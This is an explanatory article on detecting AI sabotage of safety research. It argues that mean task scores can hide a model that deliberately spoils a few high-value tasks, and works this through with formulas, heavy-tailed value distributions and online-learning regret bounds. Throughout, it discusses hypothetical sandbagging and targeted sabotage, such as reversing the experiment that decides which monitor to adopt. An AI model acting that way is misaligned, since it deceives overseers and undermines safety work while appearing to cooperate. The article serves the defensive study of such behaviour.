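# When a few tasks carry most of the value: measuring AI sabotage aimed at the most important work

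## What does it mean for an AI model's work to be useful, and how could the model sabotage it?

AI companies use their own models to do AI research, including writing code, starting and monitoring experiments, and helping people interpret the results. Some of this is safety research, which aims to keep future, more capable models under human control. Safety researchers worry that a model might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A misaligned model could have a reason to sabotage the safety research it is given. Whether anyone notices depends partly on how they measure its work, which is usually by averaging over many tasks. If a few tasks carry most of the value, the average can stay high even when most of the value is lost.

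### How much research AI models already do

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale behind the figure. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, developed the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. "Leads" means AL4, where a person gives a broad instruction and keeps watch, and the model can do most of the task itself. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5.

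OpenAI instead measures how often its agents (models that work through many steps with tools) finish what researchers ask of them. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed on their own 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Both figures are self-reported. Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-made work is risky. In the one outside investigation so far, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found human researchers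 still in control and much of the speed-up coming from their use of models as assistants, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part.

None of these numbers measures value. In September, an earlier edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put its agents' effort at 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that OpenAI had not shown 3.1 times as much scientific output. OpenAI says that people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. People therefore still make the largest decisions, but they base them on experimental results, and models help produce more and more of those results.

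### Task value, task quality and usefulness

Suppose a safety team at an AI company has to choose between two monitors, programs that watch an AI agent at work and stop it when it tries something dangerous. Over half a year, the team gives an AI model 1,000 tasks. Most are small, such as formatting a plot, renaming the columns of a table, repairing a broken test or summarising a paper. Some matter more, such as writing the code that scores each monitor. One task is to run the experiment that decides which monitor the company adopts.

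The final goal is to have the better monitor in place. Task value, written *v*, is what a task adds to that goal if the model does it well. A tidy plot saves a few readers a minute each. The experiment that decides between the two monitors is worth far more, but its value depends on how much better one monitor is and how likely the team was to choose the worse one without the result. If the monitors are equally good, or the team would have chosen the better one anyway, even a flawless experiment adds very little.

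Task quality, written *q*, is how well the model did the task. A score of 1 means perfect work, 0 means the team is no better or worse off than if nobody had done the task, and negative scores mean the work did harm. An unreadable plot scores about 0, because somebody throws it away and makes another. An experiment that wrongly favors the worse of two monitors scores below 0, because it leads the team to adopt that monitor with confidence. If there had been no experiment, the team would have known it was uncertain and might have run a longer trial.

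Usefulness is how much valuable work people get from a model under given working conditions. The definition includes working conditions because a team gets less out of the same model if a person has to read every line it writes than if a quick check is enough. A successful task is also less useful if someone has to spend an afternoon steering the model. OpenAI found that over half of its agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours, in the half-year before its September figures, involved at least one human intervention.

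### Bad work and deliberate bad work

If the deciding experiment gives the wrong answer, the model may have made a kind of mistake it usually avoids. It may not have known how to run such an experiment, in which case no instructions would have helped it do better. Or it may have been able to do the job properly and chosen not to. Only this last case is sabotage, which means deliberately spoiling work while appearing to cooperate.

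The wrong answer looks the same in all of these cases, and ordinary failure is common. In OpenAI's figures, agents finished only 46% of those tasks on their own, and the rate varied widely with the kind of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also describes work that looks complete but contains mistakes that take people a while to correct. These failures are roughly what we would expect, even without ill intent, from systems that are good at some things and poor at others, so nobody can infer a motive from a single bad result.

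Evaluators can separate the cases by checking whether the same model does better on a similar task that serves a different purpose. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, uses this kind of comparison. The model under test plays a research assistant inside a leading AI company. In some scenarios the research has a safety purpose, and in others it has an everyday purpose, such as improving performance in mathematics or reducing errors when a model uses tools. The evaluators also vary whether the model is threatened with replacement, so that they can measure the effect of the threat separately from that of the purpose. Other language models then grade the work, using notes for each scenario that describe good performance, mediocre performance and ways a model might sabotage the task.

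A model that is merely weak at running experiments should be about equally weak whatever the experiments are for, while a saboteur should do worse where it has a motive. How strongly a performance gap suggests sabotage depends on how closely the tasks match. Safety research may be harder than fixing tool calls, in which case an honest model would also show a gap.

Some developers use the word sabotage more broadly. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) applies it to a model that uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe, whether inadvertently or in pursuit of dangerous goals. This makes sense for a company that wants to prevent catastrophes, since a ruined safety study does the same harm whatever the cause. The narrower meaning, which covers only deliberate acts, works better for measurement because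 a saboteur can choose which tasks to fail, whereas honest mistakes happen where the work is difficult or the model is careless, and those may not be the most valuable tasks.

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. Anthropic's report gives the example of a model performing poorly on tasks where good performance could lead to its own disempowerment. Sandbagging on real work is one form of sabotage, and it mostly lowers quality towards 0, for example when the model writes slow code or withholds a promising idea. Tampering with a result can push quality below 0. A model can also sandbag on a test of its abilities, which doesn't spoil any real work but leads people to underestimate the model.

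### From many small acts to a few large ones

A model that wanted to hold back the hypothetical team could use diffuse or targeted sabotage. In diffuse sabotage, it would do slightly poor work on nearly every task, so that each took longer and came out a little worse. No single lapse would matter, but together they would harm the team's work. In targeted sabotage, it would commit a small number of harmful acts on the tasks where they do the most damage. For example, it could work well for six months and then spoil the deciding experiment.

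Anthropic's February report treats diffuse sandbagging on safety research and targeted sabotage as separate pathways to catastrophe, and rates both by frequency and complexity. Frequency is how often the model would have to misbehave, and complexity is how difficult the hardest single act would have to be. Diffuse sandbagging gets "high frequency, low complexity". Each act is easy because the model only has to do a simple job badly, but catastrophic harm would take a great many of them. Targeted sabotage gets the reverse rating. A few acts could be enough, but the model would have to find the places where a bad act has a large effect and then do serious damage there. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) already made this distinction, and the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still makes separate arguments about diffuse sandbagging and other reversible threats.

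A single strike and general poor performance are better understood as ends of a range. A model might do shoddy work on the sixty tasks that relate to the comparison of the monitors and good work on the other 940. This falls between the two ends because the model sabotages many tasks but leaves most of its work intact.

Where a threat falls in the range depends on how value is spread across tasks. For example, suppose a saboteur wants to destroy half the value of the team's 1,000 tasks by lowering the quality of the tasks it picks from 1 to 0. If all tasks are worth the same, it has to ruin 500 of them. If ten tasks together hold half the value, it has to ruin only those ten, and if the deciding experiment alone holds half, ruining that one is enough. A saboteur that can make its work harmful, lowering quality to −1, removes twice as much value per task. It then needs only 250 tasks if all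 are worth the same, or five if ten equally important tasks hold half the value.

So the more unequal the tasks are in value, the fewer acts of sabotage it takes to do the same damage, and the more targeted the threat becomes. This assumes that the model can tell which tasks matter. If it can't, it has to spoil work more or less at random, so it again needs many acts.

The people who organise the research also partly control how value is spread across tasks. Anthropic writes that it tries to avoid "betting too hard on any one experimental result" and examines a finding along more lines as it comes to rely on it more. Suppose the invented team did likewise, had three separate groups run the deciding experiment and went with the majority. A saboteur would then have to spoil two runs instead of one to get the wrong monitor adopted. Two is still a very small number out of a thousand, but each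 run now matters less. However, the team has to run the experiment three times, which it can hardly do for everything.

### Why usefulness is usually a mean score

Researchers commonly report a model's usefulness as its mean score over a set of test tasks. This is the uniform average, *Q*, which counts every task equally. OpenAI's 46% is a similar kind of figure, a success rate that doesn't weight tasks by how much each one mattered.

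Test tasks come with a way to check the answer, so a grader can mark each one as passed or failed. But they have no assigned value, because no real decision depends on them. No company, for example, adopts a safeguard on the basis of a benchmark exercise. The obvious choice is therefore to count every task once, which also lets other people repeat the measurement without arguing about whose tasks are important.

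A better argument for the mean comes from AI control, a line of research that looks for ways to get useful work out of a possibly misaligned model without letting it cause a disaster. A typical experiment scores a set of working conditions separately for safety and usefulness. The disaster is often a single dramatic act. For example, a model might be solving programming exercises while the researchers worry that it will install malicious software on the machine. Installing the software does not make the solutions any worse. A misaligned model that cares only about the rare chance to install it has no reason to do the exercises badly, so the researchers assume that it does them as an aligned model would. On that assumption, a cooperative model's mean score is a fair estimate of what people would get from a misaligned one.

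This is reasonable if the feared harm has nothing to do with the quality of the work. Even then, the mean score over the test tasks doesn't account for what would happen if a company caught its model attempting such harm. The company would probably withdraw the model, retrain it, bring in outside auditors and put tighter restrictions on whatever it deployed next, and the work it had counted on would come months late.

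The argument fails when the work itself is the target. A model that wants safety research to fail has reason to do some of it badly, so a cooperative model's score no longer predicts what the team will get. Researchers can partly fix this by testing a model that is trying to sabotage the work, as those who study diffuse sabotage already do. A saboteur that spreads its poor work over hundreds of tasks will visibly lower the mean score. But the mean gives every task equal weight. If the saboteur in the invented team formats every plot correctly, repairs every test and spoils only the experiment that decides between the monitors, a grader who makes no mistakes will record one failure in a thousand tasks.

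## How can average quality stay high while most of the value is lost?

The mean score doesn't show how much value a team loses when a model spoils its most important tasks. Measuring that loss requires a second average that weights each task by its value. A short formula gives the difference between the two averages, which can be very large even when the mean score barely moves.

### Two ways to average the same work

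Suppose a model does *N* tasks, each with a value *v* and a quality *q*. The uniform average adds up the qualities and divides by the number of tasks:

*Q* = (1/*N*) Σ *q*

The sign Σ means "add up over all the tasks". Value-weighted usefulness multiplies each quality by the value of its task before adding, and divides by the total value:

*U* = Σ *vq* / Σ *v*

This fraction is the value the team received divided by the value it would have received if the model had done every task perfectly. A *U* of 0.45 therefore means that the team got 45% of the possible value. The unit cancels, so the team can measure value in dollars, months saved or points out of a hundred and get the same answer. It only has to know how many times more valuable one task is than another, though even that is hard.

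The link between the two averages is covariance, a measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together. The covariance of value and quality is the mean of their product minus the product of their means:

Cov(*v*, *q*) = mean(*vq*) − mean(*v*) × *Q*

It is positive if the model does better work on the more valuable tasks and negative if it does worse work on them. Dividing the top and bottom of *U* by *N* gives *U* = mean(*vq*) / mean(*v*). Replacing mean(*vq*) with mean(*v*) × *Q* + Cov(*v*, *q*) then gives

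*U* = *Q* + Cov(*v*, *q*) / mean(*v*)

This holds exactly for any finite list of tasks with a positive total value. Reporting only *Q* leaves out the covariance term, which becomes strongly negative when a saboteur spoils the valuable tasks.

Economists split an industry's productivity in the same way, using the Olley-Pakes decomposition. If each firm is weighted by its market share, the industry's productivity equals the unweighted average across firms plus a covariance term, which is positive when larger firms are more productive. *Superstars or Super-Villains?* (2025), a study of firms in Indonesia, computes both parts separately for two groups of firms and then combines the groups. An AI company could do the same for safety research and all other work, which would help if it suspected that a model worked badly only on safety. The Price equation in biology uses the same algebra, with number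 of offspring in place of task value.

*U* treats the values of tasks as if they add up, which is a simplification. In the invented safety team, the code that scores the monitors feeds into the experiment that decides between them. If the code is wrong, the experiment is worthless, so a failure at either task destroys the same value. A list that assigns the full loss to both tasks counts that value twice. The formula works best for tasks that don't depend on each other.

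### Ten important tasks in a thousand

Suppose 990 of the safety team's 1,000 tasks have value 1 and the other ten have value 100. These values are made up, so the results are only illustrative. The total value is 990 + 1,000 = 1,990, so the ten important tasks are 1% of the tasks but account for just over half of the value.

If the model does everything at quality 0.9, both averages are 0.9. If it then drops its quality to 0 on the ten important tasks and leaves the rest alone, the qualities add up to 990 × 0.9 = 891, so *Q* falls only to 0.891. The value received is also 891, out of 1,990, so *U* falls to about 0.448. The formula gives the same answer, since the covariance is −0.882, the mean value is 1.99, and 0.891 − 0.882/1.99 is 0.448.

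| What the model does | *Q* | *U* |
|---|---|---|
| Does every task at 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Reduces ten ordinary tasks to 0 | 0.891 | 0.895 |
| Reduces the ten important tasks to 0 | 0.891 | 0.448 |
| Does every task at 0.448 | 0.448 | 0.448 |

A team that sees only *Q* can't distinguish the second row from the third, although the model destroys about a hundred times as much value in the third. The second row is also roughly what accidental failures would look like. If the model failed at ten tasks picked at random, there would be about a 90% chance that none of them were among the ten important ones.

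The drop in *Q* is small even compared with random variation. If the model either passed or failed each task, with a 90% chance of passing, the standard deviation of *Q* across batches of 1,000 tasks would be about 0.0095, slightly more than the 0.009 drop caused by the sabotage. Diffuse sabotage that did the same damage evenly across tasks would halve the mean score.

More generally, suppose a saboteur lowers quality by an amount *d* on a fraction *p* of the tasks, which hold a share *L* of the value. Then *Q* falls by *p* × *d* and *U* falls by *L* × *d*. The loss of value is therefore *L*/*p* times the drop in the mean score, or about 50 times in the example. The potential damage depends on how much of the value a small fraction of tasks can hold.

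### Heavy tails and the top share

Human height varies far less than the population of American towns. Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest adult on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest. In the 2000 census, New York had 8 million inhabitants and Duffield, Virginia, had 52, a ratio of more than 150,000. The tallest 1% of people account for barely more than 1% of all human height, but Newman calculates that the largest 10% of American cities hold about 60% of the country's people.

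City sizes have a heavy-tailed distribution, where very large values are common enough for a few cases to make up much of the total. If task value is distributed this way, a few tasks can be worth more than all the others together, but if it is distributed like human height, a saboteur would gain little by targeting any small set of tasks.

The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution, which has a smallest value *v*<sub>min</sub> and a tail exponent α. The fraction of tasks worth more than *x* is (*v*<sub>min</sub>/*x*)<sup>α</sup>. A lower α means more inequality, because large values are more common. Doubling *x* leaves a quarter as many tasks above it when α = 2, but almost half as many when α = 1.16.

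The top share *L*(*p*), the part of all value held by the most valuable fraction *p* of tasks, takes two steps to work out. To be in that top fraction, a task must be worth at least *v*<sub>min</sub> × *p*<sup>−1/α</sup>. And in a Pareto distribution with α above 1, the tasks above any threshold are worth α/(α − 1) times the threshold on average, so the average in the top fraction is *p*<sup>−1/α</sup> times the average overall. Multiplying by the fraction of tasks *p* gives

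*L*(*p*) = *p*<sup>1 − 1/α</sup>

Taleb and Douady (2014) derive the same formula in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*. Newman's version looks different only because his exponent is one higher, so his 2.5 corresponds to α = 1.5 here. If α is 1 or less, the mean value is infinite and the formula no longer applies. Newman shows that nearly all of the total is then in the extreme tail.

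The 80/20 rule, by which 20% of cases hold 80% of the total, corresponds to an α of about 1.16. Taleb and Douady point out that the rule applies again within the top 20%, so 4% of cases hold 64% of the total and 0.8% hold 51%. The top 1% holds about 53%.

Task values could also follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of value follows the ordinary bell curve. Its spread σ is the standard deviation of that logarithm. With σ = 1, a task one standard deviation above the middle is worth 2.7 times the median task, and with σ = 2 it is worth 7.4 times as much. *Bayesian approach to Lorenz curve using time series grouped data* (2019) gives the share held by the bottom fraction of a lognormal distribution, and by symmetry the top share is

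*L*(*p*) = Φ(σ + Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*))

Here Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve below x, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a fraction back to x. For the top 1%, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.01) is −2.33, so with σ = 2 the share is Φ(−0.33), or 37%.

The table applies these formulas to a saboteur that identifies the top 1% of tasks without error, does them at quality 0 and does all other tasks at quality 0.9. Average quality *Q* is 0.891 in every row. The rows show only what would follow from different degrees of inequality in task value, because how unequal research tasks really are is an empirical question.

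| How value is spread | Share held by the top 1% | *U* after the sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks equal | 1% | 0.89 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 9% | 0.82 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 10% | 0.81 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 22% | 0.71 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 37% | 0.57 |
| Pareto, α = 1.16 | 53% | 0.42 |

The invented example, in which ten tasks held half the value, is thus close to the 80/20 rule. When value is spread more evenly, the saboteur does much less damage. At α = 2 it destroys a tenth of the value, which is serious but would not ruin the team's work.

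The type of distribution matters as well as how unequal it is. In a lognormal with σ = 2.4, the top 1% of tasks hold 53% of the value, the same share as in the 80/20 Pareto. But the top 0.1% hold 39% in the Pareto and only 25% in the lognormal, so a saboteur limited to very few acts would do more damage in the Pareto case. Newman warns that many skewed quantities that look like power laws are not, such as the abundance of North American bird species, which is probably lognormal.

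These shares describe an unlimited supply of tasks, and a real batch usually looks more equal. Taleb and Douady simulated samples from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, for which the true share of the top 1% is 66%. In samples of 1,000, the top 1% held 41% on average, and in half of the samples it held less than 37%. Even in samples of 100 million, its average share was only 61%. This is because much of the total lies in rare, very large values that most samples don't contain. In a typical batch of 1,000 tasks, a saboteur could therefore destroy a smaller share of the value than the formula suggests, but a company that measured those tasks would underestimate how much a single future task could be worth.

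Uncertainty about α also raises the expected share of value held by the top tasks. If α is 1.5, the top 1% of tasks holds 22% of the value. If α is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, the expected share is the average of 46% and 13%, or about 30%. The average α is still 1.5, but the share rises more when α drops by 0.3 than it falls when α increases by 0.3.

Measuring each team separately can also hide inequality between tasks. Taleb and Douady prove that the expected top share in pooled data is at least as high as the average of the top shares in its parts, with each part weighted by its total. Suppose one team has 500 tasks worth 10 each and another has 500 worth 1 each. Within either team, the top 1% of tasks holds 1% of the value. When the teams are pooled, the top 1% is ten tasks from the first team, which hold 1.8% of the value. A model that works for the whole company can choose which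 tasks to sabotage from the pooled list.

As companies give a model more tasks, ruining the most valuable one tends to destroy more value but lower the mean score less. Newman shows that the largest value in a Pareto sample tends to grow with the number of draws, roughly as *N*<sup>1/α</sup>. At α = 1.5, if a model does ten times as many tasks, the most valuable one will typically be worth about 4.6 times as much. Its share of the total value falls to about half of what it was, while its weight in *Q* falls to a tenth.

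### Why a false result can be worse than none

So far the spoiled tasks have scored 0, but a false result can score lower. Suppose the team knows that exactly one of two possible safeguards works, and thinks it's the first with probability 0.6. Adopting the one that works is worth 100, and adopting the other is worth 0.

With no experiment, the team adopts the first safeguard and can expect 0.6 × 100 = 60. With an honest and conclusive experiment, it always adopts the safeguard that works and gets 100, so the value of the experiment is 40. If the model reverses the result and the team believes it, the team always adopts the safeguard that doesn't work and gets 0.

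Quality is 0 if the team runs no experiment and 1 if it runs a perfect one, so each point of quality is worth 40 here. The reversed result leaves the team 60 worse off than if it had run no experiment, so its quality is −60/40, or −1.5.

The team can lose more than it could have gained because its first guess was better than chance. An honest experiment helps only if the second safeguard is the one that works, since otherwise the team would have chosen correctly anyway. That happens 40% of the time. A reversed result does harm only if the first safeguard works, which happens 60% of the time. The better the team's guess, the more lopsided this becomes:

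| Chance that the team's guess is right | Gain from an honest result | Loss from a reversed result | Quality of the reversed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | −1 |
| 60% | 40 | 60 | −1.5 |
| 80% | 20 | 80 | −4 |
| 90% | 10 | 90 | −9 |

The experiment in the last row is a routine check of something the team already believes. Done well, it adds only 10, so it would rank low on a list of valuable tasks. But a reversed result would set the team back by 90. A team that weights tasks by what they add when done well can therefore miss the ones that could do the most harm. *U* accounts for such harm only if someone correctly scores the bad result's quality as far below 0.

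The last row also requires a lot of trust in the contrary result. A team that is 90% sure of its guess should abandon it only if it is more than 90% sure that the contrary result is honest. For the team with the 60% guess, the threshold is 60%. Teams should be more doubtful of surprising results about well-established matters, which limits the harm in the cases where it would be greatest.

A bad experiment can do damage even if its result isn't reversed every time. If the team believes a result that is no better than a coin toss, it picks the right safeguard half the time and gets 50, so the quality is −0.25. If the model always favors the second safeguard, the team gets 40 and the quality is −0.5. If it always favors the first, the team does what it would have done anyway, and the quality is 0. In general, a result that the team believes without question has to be right more than 60% of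 the time to be worth having.

All this seems to contradict the Value of Information Theorem, a result in decision theory by which free information never makes a decision worse in expectation and very often makes it better. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces the theorem to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson, although philosophers more often cite later proofs by Leonard Savage and I. J. Good. The theorem depends on defining the practical value of a set of beliefs as the value of the option it leads a person to choose. In Pettigrew's example, if someone's beliefs about the weather lead her to take an umbrella to the shops and it rains, those beliefs are worth whatever walking in the rain with an umbrella is worth to her. Likewise, believing in the second safeguard is worth 100 if the safeguard works and 0 if it doesn't.

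Information can be worth having in expectation and still leave the decision-maker worse off, because the expectation uses the decision-maker's own probabilities before the information arrives. Suppose the safety team thinks there is a 90% chance that the model reports the result honestly and a 10% chance that it reverses it. The team expects 0.9 × 100 = 90 from following the result, compared with 60 from guessing. Running the experiment is therefore sensible, but the team still gets 0 if the model is in fact a saboteur.

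The proofs by Savage and Good assume that the decision-maker updates her beliefs on propositions she has learned for certain, as Graves (1989) explains in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*. A team that reads a report in favor of the second safeguard has learned for certain only that the model wrote the report, so it goes beyond its evidence if it treats the safeguard's success as equally certain. Graves extends the theorem to people who learn something uncertain and adjust their beliefs by a rule proposed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. So a team can expect to gain from a report it only partly trusts, but that expectation is no more reliable than its judgment of how far to trust the model. A team that knew the result was reversed could do the opposite and get the full 100.

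*Towards a Theory of Pragmatic Information* (2024) similarly distinguishes how much a message changes a decision from how much the message is worth. The paper measures the change in bits, based on how much the message shifts the probabilities of the decision-maker's choices. Useful information and disinformation get the same score if they shift those probabilities equally. For example, a report that the second safeguard works would move the team from the first safeguard to the second whether the report was true or false. Anyone who judged the experiment by its influence on the decision would rate the true and false reports equally.

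Suppose all ten important tasks in the thousand-task example are experiments like the one with the 60% guess, and the model reverses every result. Each scores −1.5 instead of 0.9. *Q* becomes (891 − 15)/1,000, or about 0.876. *U* becomes (891 − 1,500)/1,990, or about −0.31. The team would have been better off without the model, even though the mean score has fallen by less than 0.03. If the model does some of the experiments at 0.9, *U* still falls below 0 once it reverses eight of the ten results.

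This example is close to a worst case. Few important tasks are all-or-nothing choices between two options, and a careful team wouldn't believe ten surprising results without checking any of them. The outcome also depends on how unequally value is spread across tasks. If value is lognormal with σ = 2, giving the top 1% of tasks a score of −1.5 brings *U* to roughly 0. If value follows a Pareto distribution with α = 2, the same change leaves *U* at 0.66.

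### When the uniform average is good enough

The covariance of two quantities is their correlation multiplied by both of their standard deviations, so the gap between the averages is

*U* − *Q* = correlation(*v*, *q*) × [SD(*v*) / mean(*v*)] × SD(*q*)

where SD is the standard deviation. When the model reduced the ten important tasks to 0, the correlation was −1, because the model spoiled every valuable task and no others. The spread of value was 4.95 times its mean, and the spread of quality was 0.0895. Together they give the gap of −0.443. If any one of the three is close to zero and the others are not very large, *Q* is a good substitute for *U*.

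In one case, the tasks are nearly equal in value, which guarantees a limit on the loss whatever the saboteur does. The fraction of value lost, 1 − *U*, can't exceed (1 − *Q*) times the ratio of the highest task value to the mean. If no task is worth more than twice the average, a *Q* of 0.95 ensures that *U* is at least 0.90. This is true even if the model makes some of its work harmful, as long as *Q* includes the negative scores. In the thousand-task example, the highest value is 50 times the mean, so the guarantee is useless.

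Heavy tails weaken this protection as the work accumulates. Newman shows that the variance of a Pareto distribution is infinite when α is 2 or less. Any finite list of tasks still has a finite spread, so the formula for the gap still holds. But the spread relative to the mean tends to keep growing as the list gets longer, so a company can't measure it once on a small set of tasks and assume it will stay the same.

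*Q* is also adequate if quality is unrelated to value, however unequal the tasks are. For example, a model might fail whenever a file is in an unfamiliar format, and important files might be no more likely than others to be in that format. *Q* then matches *U* on average over many batches, but the two can differ in any one batch. If the model passes or fails each of the thousand tasks independently, with a 90% chance of passing, *U* has a standard deviation of about 0.048, five times that of *Q*. The team loses about 5% of the total value if the model fails a single important task by chance. So even for an honest model, *Q* is a poor measure of what the team got in a single half-year, and estimating *U* from a small sample of tasks is even harder.

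Quality can vary with a task's value without any sabotage. Important tasks may be harder, for example. If an honest model's quality is 0.6 on the ten important tasks and 0.9 on the rest, *Q* is 0.897 and *U* is 0.749. Quality may instead be higher on the important tasks if people supervise them more closely. If supervision raises quality to 1 on those ten tasks and the model's quality is 0.8 on the others, *Q* is 0.802 and *U* is 0.901, so the uniform average understates how useful the model is.

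## When is it safe to judge an AI by its average performance?

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described situations in which only a model's average performance matters. He called a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about how the model behaves over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. A company in this position can keep retraining its model on the decisions that come up, without having to predict every difficult case in advance, because the mistakes the model makes in the meantime will do little harm.

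Christiano proposed solving this simpler part of the alignment problem first and leaving catastrophes for separate work. The setting excludes, for example, any AI system that could quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training. Some serious harm is still possible, and Christiano pointed out that a situation could deteriorate in thousands of small steps if nobody understood them.

### What the argument promises

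Suppose a model makes *T* decisions in a row. At step *t* it receives an input and produces an output *y*. Christiano writes *U<sub>t</sub>*(*y*) for the expected utility, meaning how good an outcome people can expect, if the model produces *y* at step *t* and then behaves as an aligned model would. This isolates the effect of one decision, because any later mistake counts against the step where the model makes it.

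ρ (rho) is a limit on how much can depend on one output. At any step, the values of *U<sub>t</sub>* for any two outputs differ by at most ρ. The retraining delay *k* is the number of steps before training takes effect. The company can train the model on everything up to step *t* before the model makes decision *t* + *k*.

The target is a total utility within O(ρ*k*√*T*) of what an aligned model would achieve, where O(…) means "at most some fixed multiple of". *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) restates the target in this form and applies it to AI research. The shortfall relative to the aligned model is called regret in online learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with systems that learn as they act.

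The limit on total loss grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so the limit per decision shrinks as the number of decisions grows. If ρ, *k* and the fixed multiple are all 1, the model loses at most 10 units over 100 decisions and at most 100 units over 10,000, so the limit per decision falls from 0.1 to 0.01. If *k* is 10 instead, it takes a hundred times as many decisions to reach the same limit per decision.

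The proof has two steps. First, imagine an aligned model making every decision, and replace its outputs with the real model's outputs one at a time. Each replacement costs some utility, and these costs add up to the total regret. Second, retraining keeps their sum small. Liu (2025), in *Online Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails*, reviews the standard proof for gradient descent, which adjusts a model slightly after each decision in the direction that would have lowered its loss. If *D* is the greatest distance between two possible settings of the model, *G* the steepest slope of the loss and η the step size, the regret is at most

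*D*²/(2η) + η*G*²*T*/2

The first term grows as the steps get smaller, because small steps take a long time to correct a bad starting point. Larger steps increase the second term because they adjust too much to the latest decision. Setting η to *D*/(*G*√*T*) makes the two terms equal, and they add up to *GD*√*T*.

This holds even if the tasks change over time. The model may do badly on a new kind of task at first, but retraining corrects it, and in a low-stakes setting its mistakes before then are tolerable. That is why Christiano thought retraining on recent decisions could be enough. The main remaining difficulty is finding an objective that correctly identifies good outputs.

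### Average utility and average quality

Christiano measures regret in utility, so a mistake on an important decision already counts for more. If an aligned model would do every task perfectly, the regret divided by the total value is 1 − *U*. His argument therefore concerns value-weighted usefulness, *U*, and doesn't support using an unweighted quality score, *Q*, or training on one. If the company's grader marks every task out of 1, retraining lowers 1 − *Q*, and failures on a few important tasks hardly affect the training signal.

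For example, suppose a model does a million tasks, of which 1,000 are worth 1,000 each and the rest are worth 1 each. No task accounts for more than about 0.05% of the total value, so the setting is low-stakes by ordinary standards. But the 1,000 important tasks together account for about half the value, so a model that fails all of them and does everything else perfectly has a *Q* of 0.999 and a *U* of about 0.5. The company can tolerate a few failures on important tasks while it waits to retrain the model, but it still has to notice that the failures are on important tasks.

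### What happens when stakes are heavy-tailed

A task's stake is the difference in utility between its best and worst outputs. The limit ρ must be at least as large as the largest stake. This is a problem if stakes follow a Pareto distribution with shape parameter α, because the largest of *T* stakes then grows roughly like *T*<sup>1/α</sup>, by Newman's result.

The rest is a rough calculation, not a published theorem. If α is above 1, the total value at stake grows in proportion to *T*. The bound ρ√*T* grows like *T*<sup>1/α</sup> × *T*<sup>1/2</sup>, so relative to the total it changes like

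*T*<sup>1/α − 1/2</sup>

This bound shrinks towards zero only if α is above 2. For lower values of α, it eventually exceeds the total value at stake and becomes uninformative.

However, ρ√*T* treats every decision as if it were the most important one. Orabona and Pál (2016), in *Scale-Free Online Learning*, prove a finer bound, proportional to

√(*a*<sub>1</sub>² + *a*<sub>2</sub>² + … + *a<sub>T</sub>*²)

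where *a<sub>t</sub>* is the size of the possible loss at step *t*. With equal stakes this is the same as ρ√*T*. In the million-task example, with *k* and all constants set to 1, the original bound allows the model to lose half the value, while the finer one allows only 1.6%.

The algorithm adjusts how strongly it reacts to each new loss based on the sizes of the losses so far, so nobody has to know the largest stake in advance. This is useful when stakes are heavy-tailed, because past tasks are a poor guide to how large the next stake could be. An algorithm that assumes a maximum loss can have arbitrarily large regret if a later loss exceeds it.

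When α is between 1 and 2, a few of the largest stakes dominate the sum of squares, so the square root of that sum typically grows like *T*<sup>1/α</sup>. The finer bound therefore falls like *T*<sup>1/α − 1</sup> relative to the total value. When α is above 2, it falls like *T*<sup>−1/2</sup>, as it does for equal stakes. The table shows both bounds divided by the total value at stake, again with *k* and all constants set to 1.

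| How stakes are spread | ρ√*T* bound, 1,000 decisions | ρ√*T* bound, 1 million | Finer bound, 1,000 decisions | Finer bound, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Pareto, α = 1.16 | 12 | 149 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

So the argument still holds with heavy tails, but the bound can shrink very slowly as the number of decisions grows. Halving it takes four times as many decisions when stakes are equal, but about 150 times as many at α = 1.16, the 80/20 case.

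The same sum of squares appears in the economics of firms. Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud (2024), in *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth*, treat a company as a collection of units that grow independently. If the units are about equal in size, their good and bad years largely cancel out, and the volatility of the company's growth falls as its size to the power of −0.5. If a few units dominate, much less cancels out and volatility falls more slowly. Among listed American companies, it falls only as size to the power of about −0.2. Unequal units can't be the whole explanation, though, because other predictions of these models don't match the data.

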